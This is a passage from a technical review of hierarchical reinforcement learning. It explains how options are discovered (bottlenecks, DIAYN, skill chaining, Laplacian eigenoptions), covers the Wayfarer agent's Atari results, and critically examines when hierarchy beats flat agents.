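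Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on separate image-processing tools, which favour distinct objects. Some of its subgoals involve things the agent can't control, such as moving enemies. They suggest filtering out such subgoals by estimating what the agent can influence.

### Too much detail or too little

Adding an irrelevant lamp to the key corridor doubles the number of full states. If a subgoal specifies the lamp, the agent has to learn the same skill twice, once with the lamp on and once with it off. Leaving out the key, however, merges two situations that require opposite moves.

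The same tension limits transfer between tasks. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) describe each state by predictions of what will happen next, and prove that under certain conditions a policy learned on these descriptions stays optimal in a new task. But the policy applies only where the two tasks share abstract states, and a finer abstraction leaves fewer shared states. They work around this limit by having the agent learn skills on the same descriptions, so that it can combine those skills in tasks it has never seen.

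The right amount of detail also depends on which part of the agent uses it. A subgoal of standing at the door can safely ignore the key, but the upper level usually has to take the key into account before choosing that subgoal. The novelty-based agent lets its subgoals ignore such details, but its upper level also makes little use of the current state when choosing among them. It gives each option a single exploration score, averaged over all the states where the option's subgoal holds. Apart from that score, it considers only how reachable the subgoal is from the current state. A subgoal such as "player at the lower left" therefore gets the same exploration score whether the agent has searched the current room thoroughly or barely entered it.

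## How options are discovered without task reward

Option-critic and feudal networks learn little until the agent finds a reward. In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) point out that reward-driven discovery therefore fails in the tasks that need it most. An agent that is unlikely to reach the reward with primitive actions is just as unlikely to discover options that would take it there. Frequent rewards don't necessarily help. In a maze that gives −1 at every step, all routes look equally bad until one reaches the exit.

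The alternative is to reward each option for something the agent can measure from its own experience, and use the task reward only to choose among options. Klissarov and colleagues survey many such signals, including bottleneck states, skills that a classifier can tell apart, chains of skills that lead back from a goal, and the large-scale shape of the state space, which a matrix called the graph Laplacian captures.

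### Bottleneck states

A bottleneck is a small set of states, such as a doorway between two rooms, that the agent has to pass through to reach a larger region. Most methods for finding bottlenecks treat states as points in a graph and link two points if a single action leads from one to the other.

One approach is to split the graph in two by removing as few links as possible. Suppose two rooms of nine cells each share one doorway. Removing the single link between the doorway and one of the rooms separates the rooms, whereas cutting off even one corner cell means removing two links. The smallest cut is therefore at the doorway. The corresponding option can usually start anywhere, gets a reward of 1 for reaching the doorway, and stops there.

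The graph is the main weakness, because a video game has far too many possible screens to list with all their links. Some of these methods also need the agent to solve the task first. An early one, for example, looks for states that occur in successful attempts but not in failed ones.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", is a 2019 method that needs no graph. The agent picks a skill number z at random and follows a policy that takes both z and the state as input. Meanwhile, a classifier learns to guess z from the states the agent visits. The reward for following skill z in state s is

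log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, the reward is log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28, in a state where the classifier is 90% sure of the right answer. It is zero where the classifier can only guess, and about −0.92 where it gives the right skill a probability of 10%. Each skill therefore moves towards states that the others avoid, which makes the classifier's job easier and separates the skills further.

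DIAYN also rewards random actions within each skill, so that skills differ in the states they visit. Two skills that take different actions but visit the same states get no reward for the difference. Kamat and Precup's diversity bonus instead compared the options' action probabilities.

DIAYN's objective doesn't require skills to explore widely. Two robot skills that stop a short distance apart may be easy to tell apart, and Klissarov and colleagues note that the learned skills tend to cover only a small area. Exploring can even reduce the reward, because the classifier's predictions are uncertain for rarely visited states. Later methods address parts of this problem. DADS also rewards skills for having predictable effects, which makes them easier to combine, and METRA bases its skills on the number of steps between states. DIAYN's skills are also tied to particular states, so they don't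 readily transfer to new places.

### Chains built backwards from a goal

Skill chaining works backwards from a goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal and an initiation function that estimates how likely the option is to succeed from each state. The states with a high chance of success become the subgoal of a second option, and the process repeats until some option can start from the agent's usual starting state. The agent then runs the options in order from that state to the goal.

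Each option gets a reward of 1 for reaching its subgoal, which makes the options fit together by design. Each option must still be reliable, because a chain of four options that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only about 66% of the time.

An agent can improve its initiation function after every step. If the next state meets the subgoal, the estimate for the current state moves towards 1, and otherwise it moves towards the estimate for the next state. For example, if the current estimate is 0.5, the next state's is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.53. A low estimate can mean that the option fails from that state or that the agent has rarely tried it there. Some versions therefore use an optimistic estimate when deciding whether to start the option, but a cautious one when choosing a subgoal for the next option.

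The main weakness of skill chaining is that the agent must reach the goal, through exploration or with the help of demonstrations, before it can build the first link. Skill chaining therefore doesn't help much with finding a reward, though it makes good use of one already found. Deep skill graphs, a later extension, remove this dependence by picking novel states as goals and learning chains that connect them.

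### The graph Laplacian

The Laplacian comes from the same kind of graph as bottlenecks, but it gives every state a set of coordinates instead of singling out a few important states. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked states and a 0 everywhere else, and let D be a matrix with each state's number of links on its diagonal. The Laplacian is

L = D − A

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per state, that L multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. For four states in a row, the eigenvectors are:

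| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.59 |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Fourth | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 3.41 |

These eigenvectors have length 1, so each one's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared changes between linked states. In the second eigenvector, the changes along the three links are about 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38, which gives an eigenvalue of about 0.59. The first eigenvector has the same value in every state, so it carries no information about position. The second is the smoothest of those that vary, and its values change in one direction from one end of the row to the other.

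Machado and colleagues turned each eigenvector e into a reward for moving from state s to state s′:

e(s′) − e(s)

With the second eigenvector, an agent that starts in state 4 receives a reward of 0.38 for moving to state 3, 0.54 for moving to state 2 and 0.38 for moving to state 1. The option stops in state 1 because any move from there would lower the eigenvector's value. If e is an eigenvector, so is −e, and the method uses both. Flipping the sign rewards decreases in the original value instead of increases, which gives a second option that goes to state 4.

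The resulting options, called eigenoptions, work at different time scales. The third eigenvector has high values at the two end states and low values at the two middle states, so one of its options goes to the nearer end and the other goes to the middle. Neither takes more than one step in this small example.

The reward is dense, so the agent gets feedback on its progress after nearly every move. An eigenoption stops in states where no action has a positive value, and it can start in any other state. Machado and colleagues proved that with a discount factor below 1 and finitely many states, every eigenoption has at least one state where it stops.

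### Why a few options can be worse than none

In the four-rooms grid, the first eigenoptions lead from room to room and often end far from any doorway. Only the fifth ends at the entrance to a doorway.

To measure exploration, Machado and colleagues calculated the average number of steps an agent choosing randomly among its actions and options needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. Adding the first few eigenoptions increased this number, but adding enough of them reduced it far below the number for primitive actions alone. Options that led only to doorways also increased it.

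Suppose an agent in one of the rooms picks at random among four primitive actions and two doorway options. The chance that it picks ten primitive actions in a row is (4/6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so it will seldom get far into a corner before an option takes it back to a doorway. Sutton and colleagues showed that the same options speed up planning. They can do so because a planner still considers every primitive action in every state, whereas an agent that explores at random has less time for primitive actions when it spends time on options.

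In a second test, the agent had to get from one corner of a grid to the opposite one. It used the options only to collect experience, and learned values for the primitive actions with Q-learning. Averaged over 100 trials, eigenoptions improved its performance in most settings, though again not when it had only a few of them. It did best with 64 options, many more than the four or eight that a typical option-critic agent uses.

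Machado and colleagues also tried the method on two Atari games, using the console's memory as the state. They derived 1,024 options from 25,000 observed changes in memory and picked each action by looking one step ahead in a simulator. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one option scored 28 points without using the game's reward, but an agent would still have to find that option among the 1,024.

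### Learning the Laplacian from experience

An agent that can't list its states can train a neural network to approximate the eigenvectors. The network takes an observation as input and outputs one number for each eigenvector. It is trained to change each output little between observations that are close together in time, and to keep the outputs different from one another. Without the second condition, the network could output the same constants for every observation.

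These conditions alone don't determine which outputs the network learns. In the four-state example, the sum and difference of the second and third eigenvectors, rescaled to length 1, have the same total roughness as the originals. A recent objective called ALLO solves this by ordering the outputs. Each output has to differ only from those before it, so the smoothest comes first.

Researchers combined these learned outputs with options in several ways. *The Eigenoption-Critic Framework* (2017) added an eigenvector-based reward to the task reward inside option-critic. A 2018 method worked from raw pixels but learned from a fixed set of random play, which rarely includes the states that are hard to reach. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) proposes a cycle as the remedy. The agent learns a rough representation from its early experience and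 derives options from it. The options then take the agent to new places, and the new experience improves the representation. (The successor representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, and its eigenvectors are equivalent to the Laplacian's.)

*Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) implements this cycle with neural networks. When the agent explores, it sometimes picks a random option and follows it for a random length of time. Otherwise, it takes the primitive action with the highest estimated value. The options help the agent collect experience, but it never learns which option to choose for the task.

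### Giving eigenoptions a value

*A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) tested whether learning option values would help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. As in planning, option values could carry information about a reward back across a whole option in one update.

When options were computed in advance, agents that learned the options' values reached the goal sooner than agents that used the same options only to explore. They also beat agents with doorway options in nearly all layouts. These experiments used grids of four and nine rooms, with 100 runs per method.

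To separate credit assignment from exploration, Kotamreddy and Machado then let agents take only primitive actions during training. Each action still updated the value of every option that would have taken it. After each episode, they tested the agent with its options available. With eigenoptions, the agent had a usable route sooner than with doorway options, but it sometimes stuck with a longer route than necessary.

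The advantage shrank when the agent had to discover its options while learning. In the nine-room grid, most runs did better than with exploration alone, but a few did much worse. Overestimating the value of an option does more harm than overestimating the value of an action, because the agent follows an option for many steps. In one bad run, the agent repeatedly came close to the goal and then picked an option that carried it away.

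The gains were even smaller with neural networks. When networks estimated only the values, there was a slight improvement in the nine-room environment and none in the four-room one. When networks also learned the options' policies, there was mostly no difference. Kotamreddy and Machado attribute this partly to the difficulty of deciding when an option should stop. The original rule ends an option where no action has a positive value, but a single network update changes the estimates for many states at once, so no fixed threshold works reliably. A constant stopping probability of 0.1 made learning slow and erratic. They settled on stopping after ten steps, which could leave the agent pushing against a wall for the remaining steps.

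### Wayfarer

In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado presented Wayfarer, an agent that discovers eigenoptions and learns their values at the same time, from Atari screens. It consists of three networks:

- The representation network learns six Laplacian outputs. The first is constant, so the agent uses the other five.
- The skill network learns ten options, two for each of those five outputs. One gets a reward for raising the output over three steps, and the other for lowering it.
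- The main network learns from the game's score. It estimates the value of each of the 18 primitive actions and each of the ten options, and picks the highest. Random noise in its weights makes it try different choices.

All three learn from the same stored experience and update together. The skill network trains all ten options on every batch, regardless of which one was running, so options the agent rarely picks don't fall behind.

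#### Filtering out what the agent cannot control

The Laplacian favours features that change slowly, which may have nothing to do with the agent. In Freeway, the smoothest output learned from raw screens tracked the two slowest cars. An option based on that output would earn intrinsic reward as the cars moved, regardless of what the agent's chicken did.

Wayfarer's representation network therefore has a second task, called inverse dynamics. It receives two observations from the same episode, usually some steps apart, and predicts the first action the agent took between them. The chicken's movement is a good clue to that action, unlike the cars' movement. Because both tasks train the same encoder, the Laplacian outputs tend to use features that the agent can influence. With this addition, the smoothest output in Freeway followed the chicken's height on the screen.

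This remedy differs from the feature-based subgoals of Bagaria and colleagues, some of which involved moving enemies. It encourages the encoder to keep controllable features but doesn't guarantee that it discards all others. The main network has its own encoder, so its decisions can still take the traffic into account.

#### Option values and a fixed stopping probability

Each option stops with probability 0.2 at every step, so it lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play. Because this probability is fixed, the average length can't shrink to one step during training, as it tends to in option-critic. But the agent also can't learn to run an option for longer when that would be useful, and has to pick the option again instead.

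When the agent picks an option, it stores the option in the record for that step and the option's primitive actions in the records for the following steps. The main network therefore learns from the game's score both when to start an option and how to follow the same route with primitive actions. Options change as the representation changes, so an option that used to lead to a key may later lead somewhere else, but the agent can still follow the useful route with primitive actions.

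One run of Montezuma's Revenge fits this account, with the main network preferring options in newly discovered rooms and shifting to primitive actions as the rooms became familiar.

Leaving aside some rescaling, the target for an option is the reward from the next three steps plus the discounted value of the best choice in the state after that. But an option is still running after three steps about half the time (0.8³ is 51%), so the target often includes the value of a choice that the agent wasn't free to make. Each update also carries value back only three steps, however long the option lasted. If Wayfarer assigns credit faster than a flat agent, this must be mainly because its experience contains more direct routes, rather than because its updates carry value back further.

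### Scores on ten hard games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that other researchers had picked because progress on them had been slow. They used the same settings for every game, with five runs of 200 million frames each, equal to about 39 days of play. Rainbow and IQN, two flat agents that learn values without a model of the game, provide many of Wayfarer's components. DreamerV3, also flat, learns a world model and collects experience from several copies of the game at once. These are the average scores over the last 10% of training:

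| Game | Random play | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 16,930 | 18,830 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 40 | 0 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −42 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 160 | 180 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
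| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,730 | −15,883 | −29,961 | −29,709 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,055 | 1,934 | 5,829 | 1,935 |
| Surround | −10.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 435 | 0 | 1,619 |

Wayfarer had the best score in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, beating the two value-based agents by a wide margin. It did far worse than the others in Beam Rider, and both Wayfarer and DreamerV3 scored below random play in Skiing. No agent scored above zero in Pitfall!.

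To combine results across games, Lintunen and Machado rescaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and the human score as 1. Wayfarer's median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. They conclude that it beats Rainbow and IQN and matches DreamerV3.

The size of Wayfarer's lead depends on which average is used. After the same rescaling, the mean scores in the table are about 0.48 for Rainbow, 0.49 for IQN and 0.58 for DreamerV3, so Wayfarer's lead over the two value-based agents is small by this measure. It gains a lot in three games but loses much of that gain in Beam Rider and Skiing. Its median is the midpoint between its two middle results, Private Eye (0.49) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.88), and the value-based agents scored almost nothing in both games. The evidence is therefore strong that Wayfarer does better in some games with rare rewards, but much weaker that it is a better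 agent overall.

The conditions may have favoured Rainbow and IQN. Their scores came from published runs in which the agents had fewer actions to choose from and received a signal when they lost a life. Unlike Wayfarer's games, theirs also didn't randomly repeat the previous action.

Wayfarer's progress sometimes stalled early in games that need continual exploration. Lintunen and Machado suspected that the network's growing weights were slowing its learning. When they kept the size of the weights fixed, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to more than 7,000. The earlier flat agent with a bonus for unfamiliar screens still scored higher, though it trained under different conditions.

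### Removing the options and other parts

The ablations isolate the effect of the options better than the comparison with other agents, which also reflects every other difference in design. The ablations covered the same ten games, but with three runs each and half as much training.

The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, its mean was 1.21 times as high, and the average of the middle half of its results was 1.44 times as high. All three measures improved, so options seem to help. The gap between them suggests that the benefit is uneven, since a median over ten games can rise sharply when one or two games in the middle improve.

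Removing the inverse-dynamics task lowered the overall results, which supports the idea that options should concern what the agent can control. Replacing the noise in the main network with a fixed schedule of random choices also lowered them, possibly because the schedule sometimes forces the agent into a long option at a bad moment.

Another version used the options only to explore, as the 2023 method does, and never learned their values. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. Lintunen and Machado take this as evidence that option values speed up credit assignment. But this version also used the fixed schedule of random choices, and among agents that shared that schedule, learning option values seemed to improve the results only slightly. The results therefore mainly support options as a way to explore, and the evidence for faster credit assignment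 remains tentative. Kotamreddy and Machado's small gains with neural networks are consistent with this.

In other work from 2026, Vijayan and colleagues weight the Laplacian objective by novelty so that the options lead towards unfamiliar states, as described in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026). In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) build a library of behaviours from the Laplacian's eigenvectors before the task is known. An upper level then learns to switch between these behaviours. This agent needed less experience to learn than standard methods did.

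### Skills in action and in unseen rooms

Lintunen and Machado also show what individual options do. They describe this evidence as anecdotal, and it has a different standing from the scores.

After 20% of training in Pitfall!, one option crossed a deadly puddle, another jumped over holes and climbed out when it fell in, and a third travelled underground. The agent learned these difficult movements even though it never achieved a positive score in the game. But without task reward, the main network couldn't learn which of them to use.

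In Private Eye, a single option navigated streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. After 6% of training, it could already reach a gun that the player needs, which takes about 600 correct primitive actions. But the experimenters turned off random stopping for these demonstrations. In normal play, an option lasts five steps on average, so the main network would have to pick this one about 120 times in a row to reach the gun. The demonstrations are good evidence that the skill network learned a long, coherent behaviour, but they don't show how often the agent used it at that length in normal play.

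The evidence that options transfer to new situations is a similar demonstration in Montezuma's Revenge. After 0.4% of training, when the agent had seen only the first room, Lintunen and Machado placed it in rooms it had never visited and let it act without further learning. One option moved right and climbed down ladders, as it had in the first room. Another moved left and used ropes, and in a new room it also used a pole that looked like a rope. Both avoided skulls, which kill the player.

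This makes it plausible that an option can depend on what a ladder or a rope looks like rather than on where it is. But the demonstration covers only two selected options out of ten, in one game. It includes no success rate and no comparison with a flat agent placed in the same rooms. The scores on the ten games don't supply the missing evidence, because the agent kept learning in the game where its score was measured. A direct test would run all ten options from many starting points in unseen rooms and count how often they did what they had learned to do.

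## Where the benefit over a non-hierarchical agent comes from

Primitive actions are enough for an optimal policy when the agent observes the full state, so a hierarchy can't raise the best possible return. It can only help the agent explore better, learn a good policy faster, or reuse skills in later tasks. Klissarov and colleagues point out that discovering skills takes computation and sometimes extra experience, so a hierarchy helps overall only if it saves more than skill discovery uses.

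### Four tasks for a simulated ant

In 2019, Nachum and colleagues tried to separate these possible causes. Their ant-like robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push a block aside to reach a target, or push a small block to a target, with and without a maze. HIRO did best among the hierarchical agents, one of which chose among five options. Flat agents with the same learning algorithm made almost no progress in ten million steps.

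HIRO's goals normally last ten steps. This number determines both how long the robot pursues a goal while collecting experience and how many steps each upper-level update covers. The experimenters varied the two separately, with five runs per setting. Updates that covered more than one step were crucial in the corridor and in the task with the movable block, but making them longer still brought no clear gain. Pursuing each goal for longer helped in every task except the corridor. Yet even when HIRO picked a new goal at every step, it often made some progress, so duration alone didn't explain its lead.

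Committing to each choice for longer helps exploration because random moves tend to cancel out. A robot that steps left or right at random typically ends up about 10 units from its start after 100 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 units away.

### A flat agent with better experience

The next experiment trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, drawing 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. The shadow agent nearly matched HIRO, falling slightly short in the corridor. If HIRO's goals made the task easier to learn, the shadow agent should have stayed behind.

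It needed multi-step returns to do so. An ordinary update uses one reward and the estimated value of the next state, while a three-step return, which worked best, adds up three rewards before using an estimate. Multi-step returns had not helped flat agents that learned only from their own experience, so those agents' main problem was the data they collected.

Two further agents tested whether flat policies could collect such data without HIRO:

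- **Explore & Exploit** trains one policy on the task reward and another to reach randomly generated positions. At regular intervals, it picks the first policy with a probability of 80% and the second with a probability of 20%.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five policies on the task reward and regularly picks one of them at random.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched HIRO in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short in the block-pushing maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short in the task with the movable block. Keeping a policy for several steps almost always worked better than switching at every step.

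Nachum and colleagues call these agents non-hierarchical, but each one follows one of several policies for a while before switching, much like a hierarchy whose upper level chooses at random. The experiment therefore shows that the upper level's learned choices were mostly unnecessary here, but not that a single policy exploring one action at a time would have been enough. Both HIRO and its imitators also did worse when their policies shared one network, so having separate networks mattered too.

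The findings come from a few tasks in one simulator. All the hierarchies made upper-level choices at fixed intervals. Their goals were position coordinates, which suit these tasks unusually well, and Explore & Exploit benefited from using the same coordinates. None of the experiments tested whether skills transfer to a new task.

### An earlier warning from the four-rooms grid

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) had already questioned what options add. At the time, researchers often gave an agent new options partway through training and taught the options their policies using experience replay, which is repeated training on stored experience. They then compared this agent with one that had neither options nor replay.

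In the four-rooms grid, Jong and colleagues had one agent learn four doorway options by replay after 20 episodes. A second agent had no options but replayed its experience four times, which took the same number of updates. Both improved by the same amount. Replay is now standard for flat agents too, so comparisons without it provide little evidence about whether options help today.

Options could also slow learning badly. An agent that had perfect doorway options from the start learned more slowly than one using ordinary Q-learning. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, and until the agent first found the goal, randomly chosen options kept returning the agent to the doorways. Options helped when the agent received them after 20 episodes, or when they were unavailable in the goal's room.

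Exploring more systematically, with optimistic initialisation, removed both the harm and the benefit of options. In this method, the agent starts with high value estimates for every choice and lowers them with experience, so it tries them all. Agents with and without options then learned equally fast, even when one option led straight to the goal. They still had to try every primitive action often enough to rule out the bad ones.

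Options were more useful when they replaced primitive actions. One agent was limited to options outside the goal's room and to primitive actions inside it. It learned quickly because it made decisions in far fewer than the grid's 104 states. But this restriction required knowing which room held the goal. An agent that had to explore the other three rooms first would already have done much of the work that the options were supposed to save.

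### When theory predicts a saving

A hierarchy shortens the sequence of decisions, but its upper level may have more options to choose from. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms*, bound the resulting regret for a fixed set of options. Leaving out logarithms and a smaller term, their bound is proportional to

(H² / τ) × S × √(O × K)

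where H is the length of an episode, τ the average duration of an option, S the number of states, O the number of options and K the number of episodes. The flat bound they use for comparison has the number of primitive actions in place of O and no division by τ. With eight options that last ten steps on average, against four primitive actions, the hierarchical bound is √2/10, or about 14%, of the flat one.

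These are upper limits, so the real saving could be different. The formula also measures regret against the best policy that the given options allow. If none of these options reaches the goal, the agent can have low regret and still fail the task. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) proves that in some simple cases, regret with options can be much smaller than with primitive actions.

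Drappo and colleagues also analyse an agent that first learns each option separately and then learns to choose among them. It must still be given the options' start and end conditions, and the best behaviour inside each option must match the best behaviour for the whole task. Its regret bound grows in proportion to K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes, while the flat agent's bound grows in proportion to √K. The hierarchical agent can have the lower bound if the subproblems are small and short, but this advantage halves each time K grows 64-fold.

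The number of options matters as well. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that the data a two-level agent needs is proportional to

S × G × O / (1 − γⁿ)³ + S × O × A × n³

where G is the number of goals, A the number of primitive actions and n the average duration of an option. (Both terms also depend equally on the accuracy required.) The first term is for the upper level and the second for the lower one.

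Suppose there is one goal, four primitive actions and γ = 0.99. A flat agent corresponds to the first term with n = 1 and O = 4, which gives 4 million per state. Eight options lasting ten steps reduce the total to about 41,000. This saving depends on a small set of options being enough, because including every possible sequence of ten actions would take more than a million options and raise the total above 5 billion.

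### Tasks with repeated patterns

*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) relates this condition to how repetitive a task's solutions are. Li and colleagues study deterministic tasks with a reward only at the goal, and measure two kinds of difficulty. The difficulty of learning from existing experience is the number of available actions times the average length of the shortest solution. The difficulty of exploration depends on how likely random choices are to reach the goal.

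Suppose there are four actions, and one state's only solution is the same three-action sequence performed twice. Random choices produce this solution with probability 1 in 4,096, and the learning difficulty is 4 × 6 = 24. Adding the three-action sequence as a single fifth choice shortens the solution to two choices. The probability rises to at least 1 in 25, and the learning difficulty falls to 5 × 2 = 10. But for another state whose six-action solution doesn't contain the sequence, the probability falls to 1 in 15,625 and the learning difficulty rises to 5 × 6 = 30.

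Skills therefore help most when many solutions share the same parts. Li and colleagues proved that in some tasks with little repetition, adding any set of fixed action sequences makes learning or exploration harder. They also showed that skills can help exploration while making it harder to learn from data already collected. This gives some theoretical support to the ant results, although options that respond to the current state are more flexible than fixed sequences.

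The experiments used two grid worlds, a sliding puzzle and a small Rubik's cube, with 31 sets of action sequences for each. The best set tended to help more in environments where solutions were more repetitive. This pattern is consistent with the theory, but it comes from only four environments.

### Sending reward back in larger jumps

In the ant experiments, multi-step returns gave a flat agent most of the training benefit of a hierarchy. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) tested this more directly in small grid worlds, using tables so that the agents couldn't generalise between similar states.

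Their agents learn from hindsight actions, as in HAC. Suppose an agent passes through states 1 to 5, and its upper-level choices can last up to three steps. When it reaches state 5, it can treat state 5 as the subgoal it could have chosen in state 2, 3 or 4. If state 5 is valuable, a single update can raise the value of choosing it from all three earlier states.

A flat agent can also send a reward back several steps, but the method used for comparison stops at any action the agent now rates as inferior. The hierarchical update skips the intermediate actions. With 200 runs per setting, agents with more levels generally found shorter routes sooner. Flat agents that sent rewards back as far as possible were competitive, especially in the smaller grids.

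De Vries and colleagues then adjusted the settings so that every agent sent rewards back equally far. The hierarchical agents still did better, even when a flat policy collected their training data. This is evidence for a benefit beyond exploration, but they couldn't separate the effect of the larger jumps from that of the agent's ability to combine many policies, each trained to reach a different state.

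The hierarchy could also delay the first success. In a 20 by 20 grid, one flat agent took 3,064 steps on average to finish its first episode, while the corresponding three-level agent took 8,010. The lower levels quickly learned to reach subgoals, but the top level was still choosing them at random. The method also needs a separate policy for every possible goal state at each level, which would take too much memory in a large environment.

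### PPO and option-critic in robot mazes

A direct comparison of option-critic with a flat agent appears in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*. A simulated robot had to find a goal in three mazes, moving in one of eight directions at each step. The flat agent used PPO. These are averages over five runs:

| Maze | Training steps, PPO | Training steps, option-critic | Final path, PPO | Final path, option-critic |
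| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small obstacles | 49,191 | 44,886 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| One large obstacle | 68,684 | 42,028 | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| Four rooms | 459,397 | 175,056 | 29.4 | 31.8 |

Option-critic stopped improving much sooner in the two harder mazes, but PPO found shorter paths in all three. The PPO network was about 50 times larger, but size alone doesn't explain option-critic's faster learning, because smaller PPO networks learned even more slowly in the four-rooms maze. A more serious problem is that option-critic trained on stored experience, whereas PPO normally discards its data after a few updates. Option-critic's faster learning could therefore come from replay rather than from options, a confusion Jong and colleagues had warned about.

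In another test, the experimenters made options end only at the doorways and the goal. Training then took 350,398 steps, compared with 163,815 with learned termination, and the final path was 43.4 steps instead of 32.4. They attribute the difference to exploration. The agent explored largely by trying different options, and fixed end points gave it fewer chances to switch. The result therefore doesn't show that learned termination found better subgoals than the doorways.

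The experimenters also varied the margin that discourages options from ending. A selection of the results shows the effect:

| Margin | Training steps | Average option length | Shortest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91,826 | 1.0 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 112,610 | 5.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 239,665 | 8.7 | 33.8 |
| 0.10 | 500,336 | 33.4 | 41.8 |

The fastest agent's options lasted about one step, so its advantage can't have come from committing to an option for many steps. A better explanation may be redundant coverage, where having several options gives the upper level more chances to find a good action.

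A separate test seems to contradict it. When the experimenters forced every option to end after one step, training took 172,864 steps, compared with 118,490 for learned termination. But the standard agent's average in the four-rooms maze ranged from 112,610 to 175,056 steps across the four experiments, apparently with the same settings. That range is wider than the difference between learned and forced termination, so the effect of termination remains uncertain.

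### Matched size and computing time

More recent comparisons control for the size of the agent or the computation it uses. Some compare planners, which use a learned model to search for a sequence of actions. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* tests flat and hierarchical planners in Push-T, a block-pushing task. In the harder of two settings, a flat planner with 44 million parameters succeeded 17% of the time and one with 98 million succeeded 15%. A hierarchical planner with 94 million parameters succeeded 61% of the time. In the harder setting of a maze task, a hierarchical planner succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 59% for a flat one of nearly the same size.

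*H-JEPA* (2026) varies the amount of computation available for planning. In three of four tasks, each additional level, up to three, gave higher success with less computation. In the fourth, Push-T, two levels did at least as well as a flat planner at every budget, but three levels did poorly even with the largest budget. A planner with several time scales but only one latent space also beat the flat planner on average in all four tasks, so temporal abstraction seems to help even without a separate state abstraction for each level. These results support the idea that hierarchy can shorten a search, but they don't show that option-critic or a feudal network would learn faster.

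*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a matched test of learned options. Its agent, SOL, has only 3% more parameters than the flat agent and runs at 86% of its speed. The upper level picks an option and how long to run it, and each option has its own reward. In NetHack, a game of exploring dungeons and fighting monsters, one option learns to raise the score and the other to restore health.

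The comparison included a flat agent trained on the game score, another trained on a weighted sum of the score and the options' rewards, and a hierarchical agent trained on the score alone. After 30 billion steps, these three had similar scores and SOL was clearly ahead, so neither the options' rewards nor the hierarchy was enough by itself to match SOL.

The reason is easier to see in a smaller game, where the player has to fight a horde of zombies but can retreat to a temple to heal. Healing takes dozens of steps and earns no reward until the player returns to the fight. The other agents levelled off at about five kills, while SOL kept improving. When the method DIAYN supplied the rewards for all but one of the options, the agent learned more slowly but eventually performed about as well as SOL, so hand-written rewards weren't essential in this game.

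The benefit depended strongly on the task. In a set of navigation tasks, flat agents solved all the standard mazes with enough training. Henaff and colleagues then designed a maze in which the robot starts close to the goal but behind a wall, and has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. SOL succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other agents never did. This supports hierarchy for tasks that require such a detour, but the researchers designed the maze to require one and gave SOL options for moving in each direction.

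### Exploring with options or learning when to use them

In the ant tasks, picking policies at random worked about as well as using a trained upper level. Random picking would probably fail against the zombies, where the player has to retreat when its health is low and return once it has recovered. SOL's results therefore suggest that learning when to use an option can matter, at least when the options have useful rewards of their own.

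Exploration could still explain much of SOL's lead. A flat agent may rarely survive long enough to discover that healing leads to more kills, and in the specially designed maze it may never find the way around the wall. The 2019 study trained a flat agent on HIRO's experience, but Henaff and colleagues did not do the same with SOL's, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

The Wayfarer ablations by Lintunen and Machado don't settle the question either, because the version that used options only to explore also scheduled its random choices differently.

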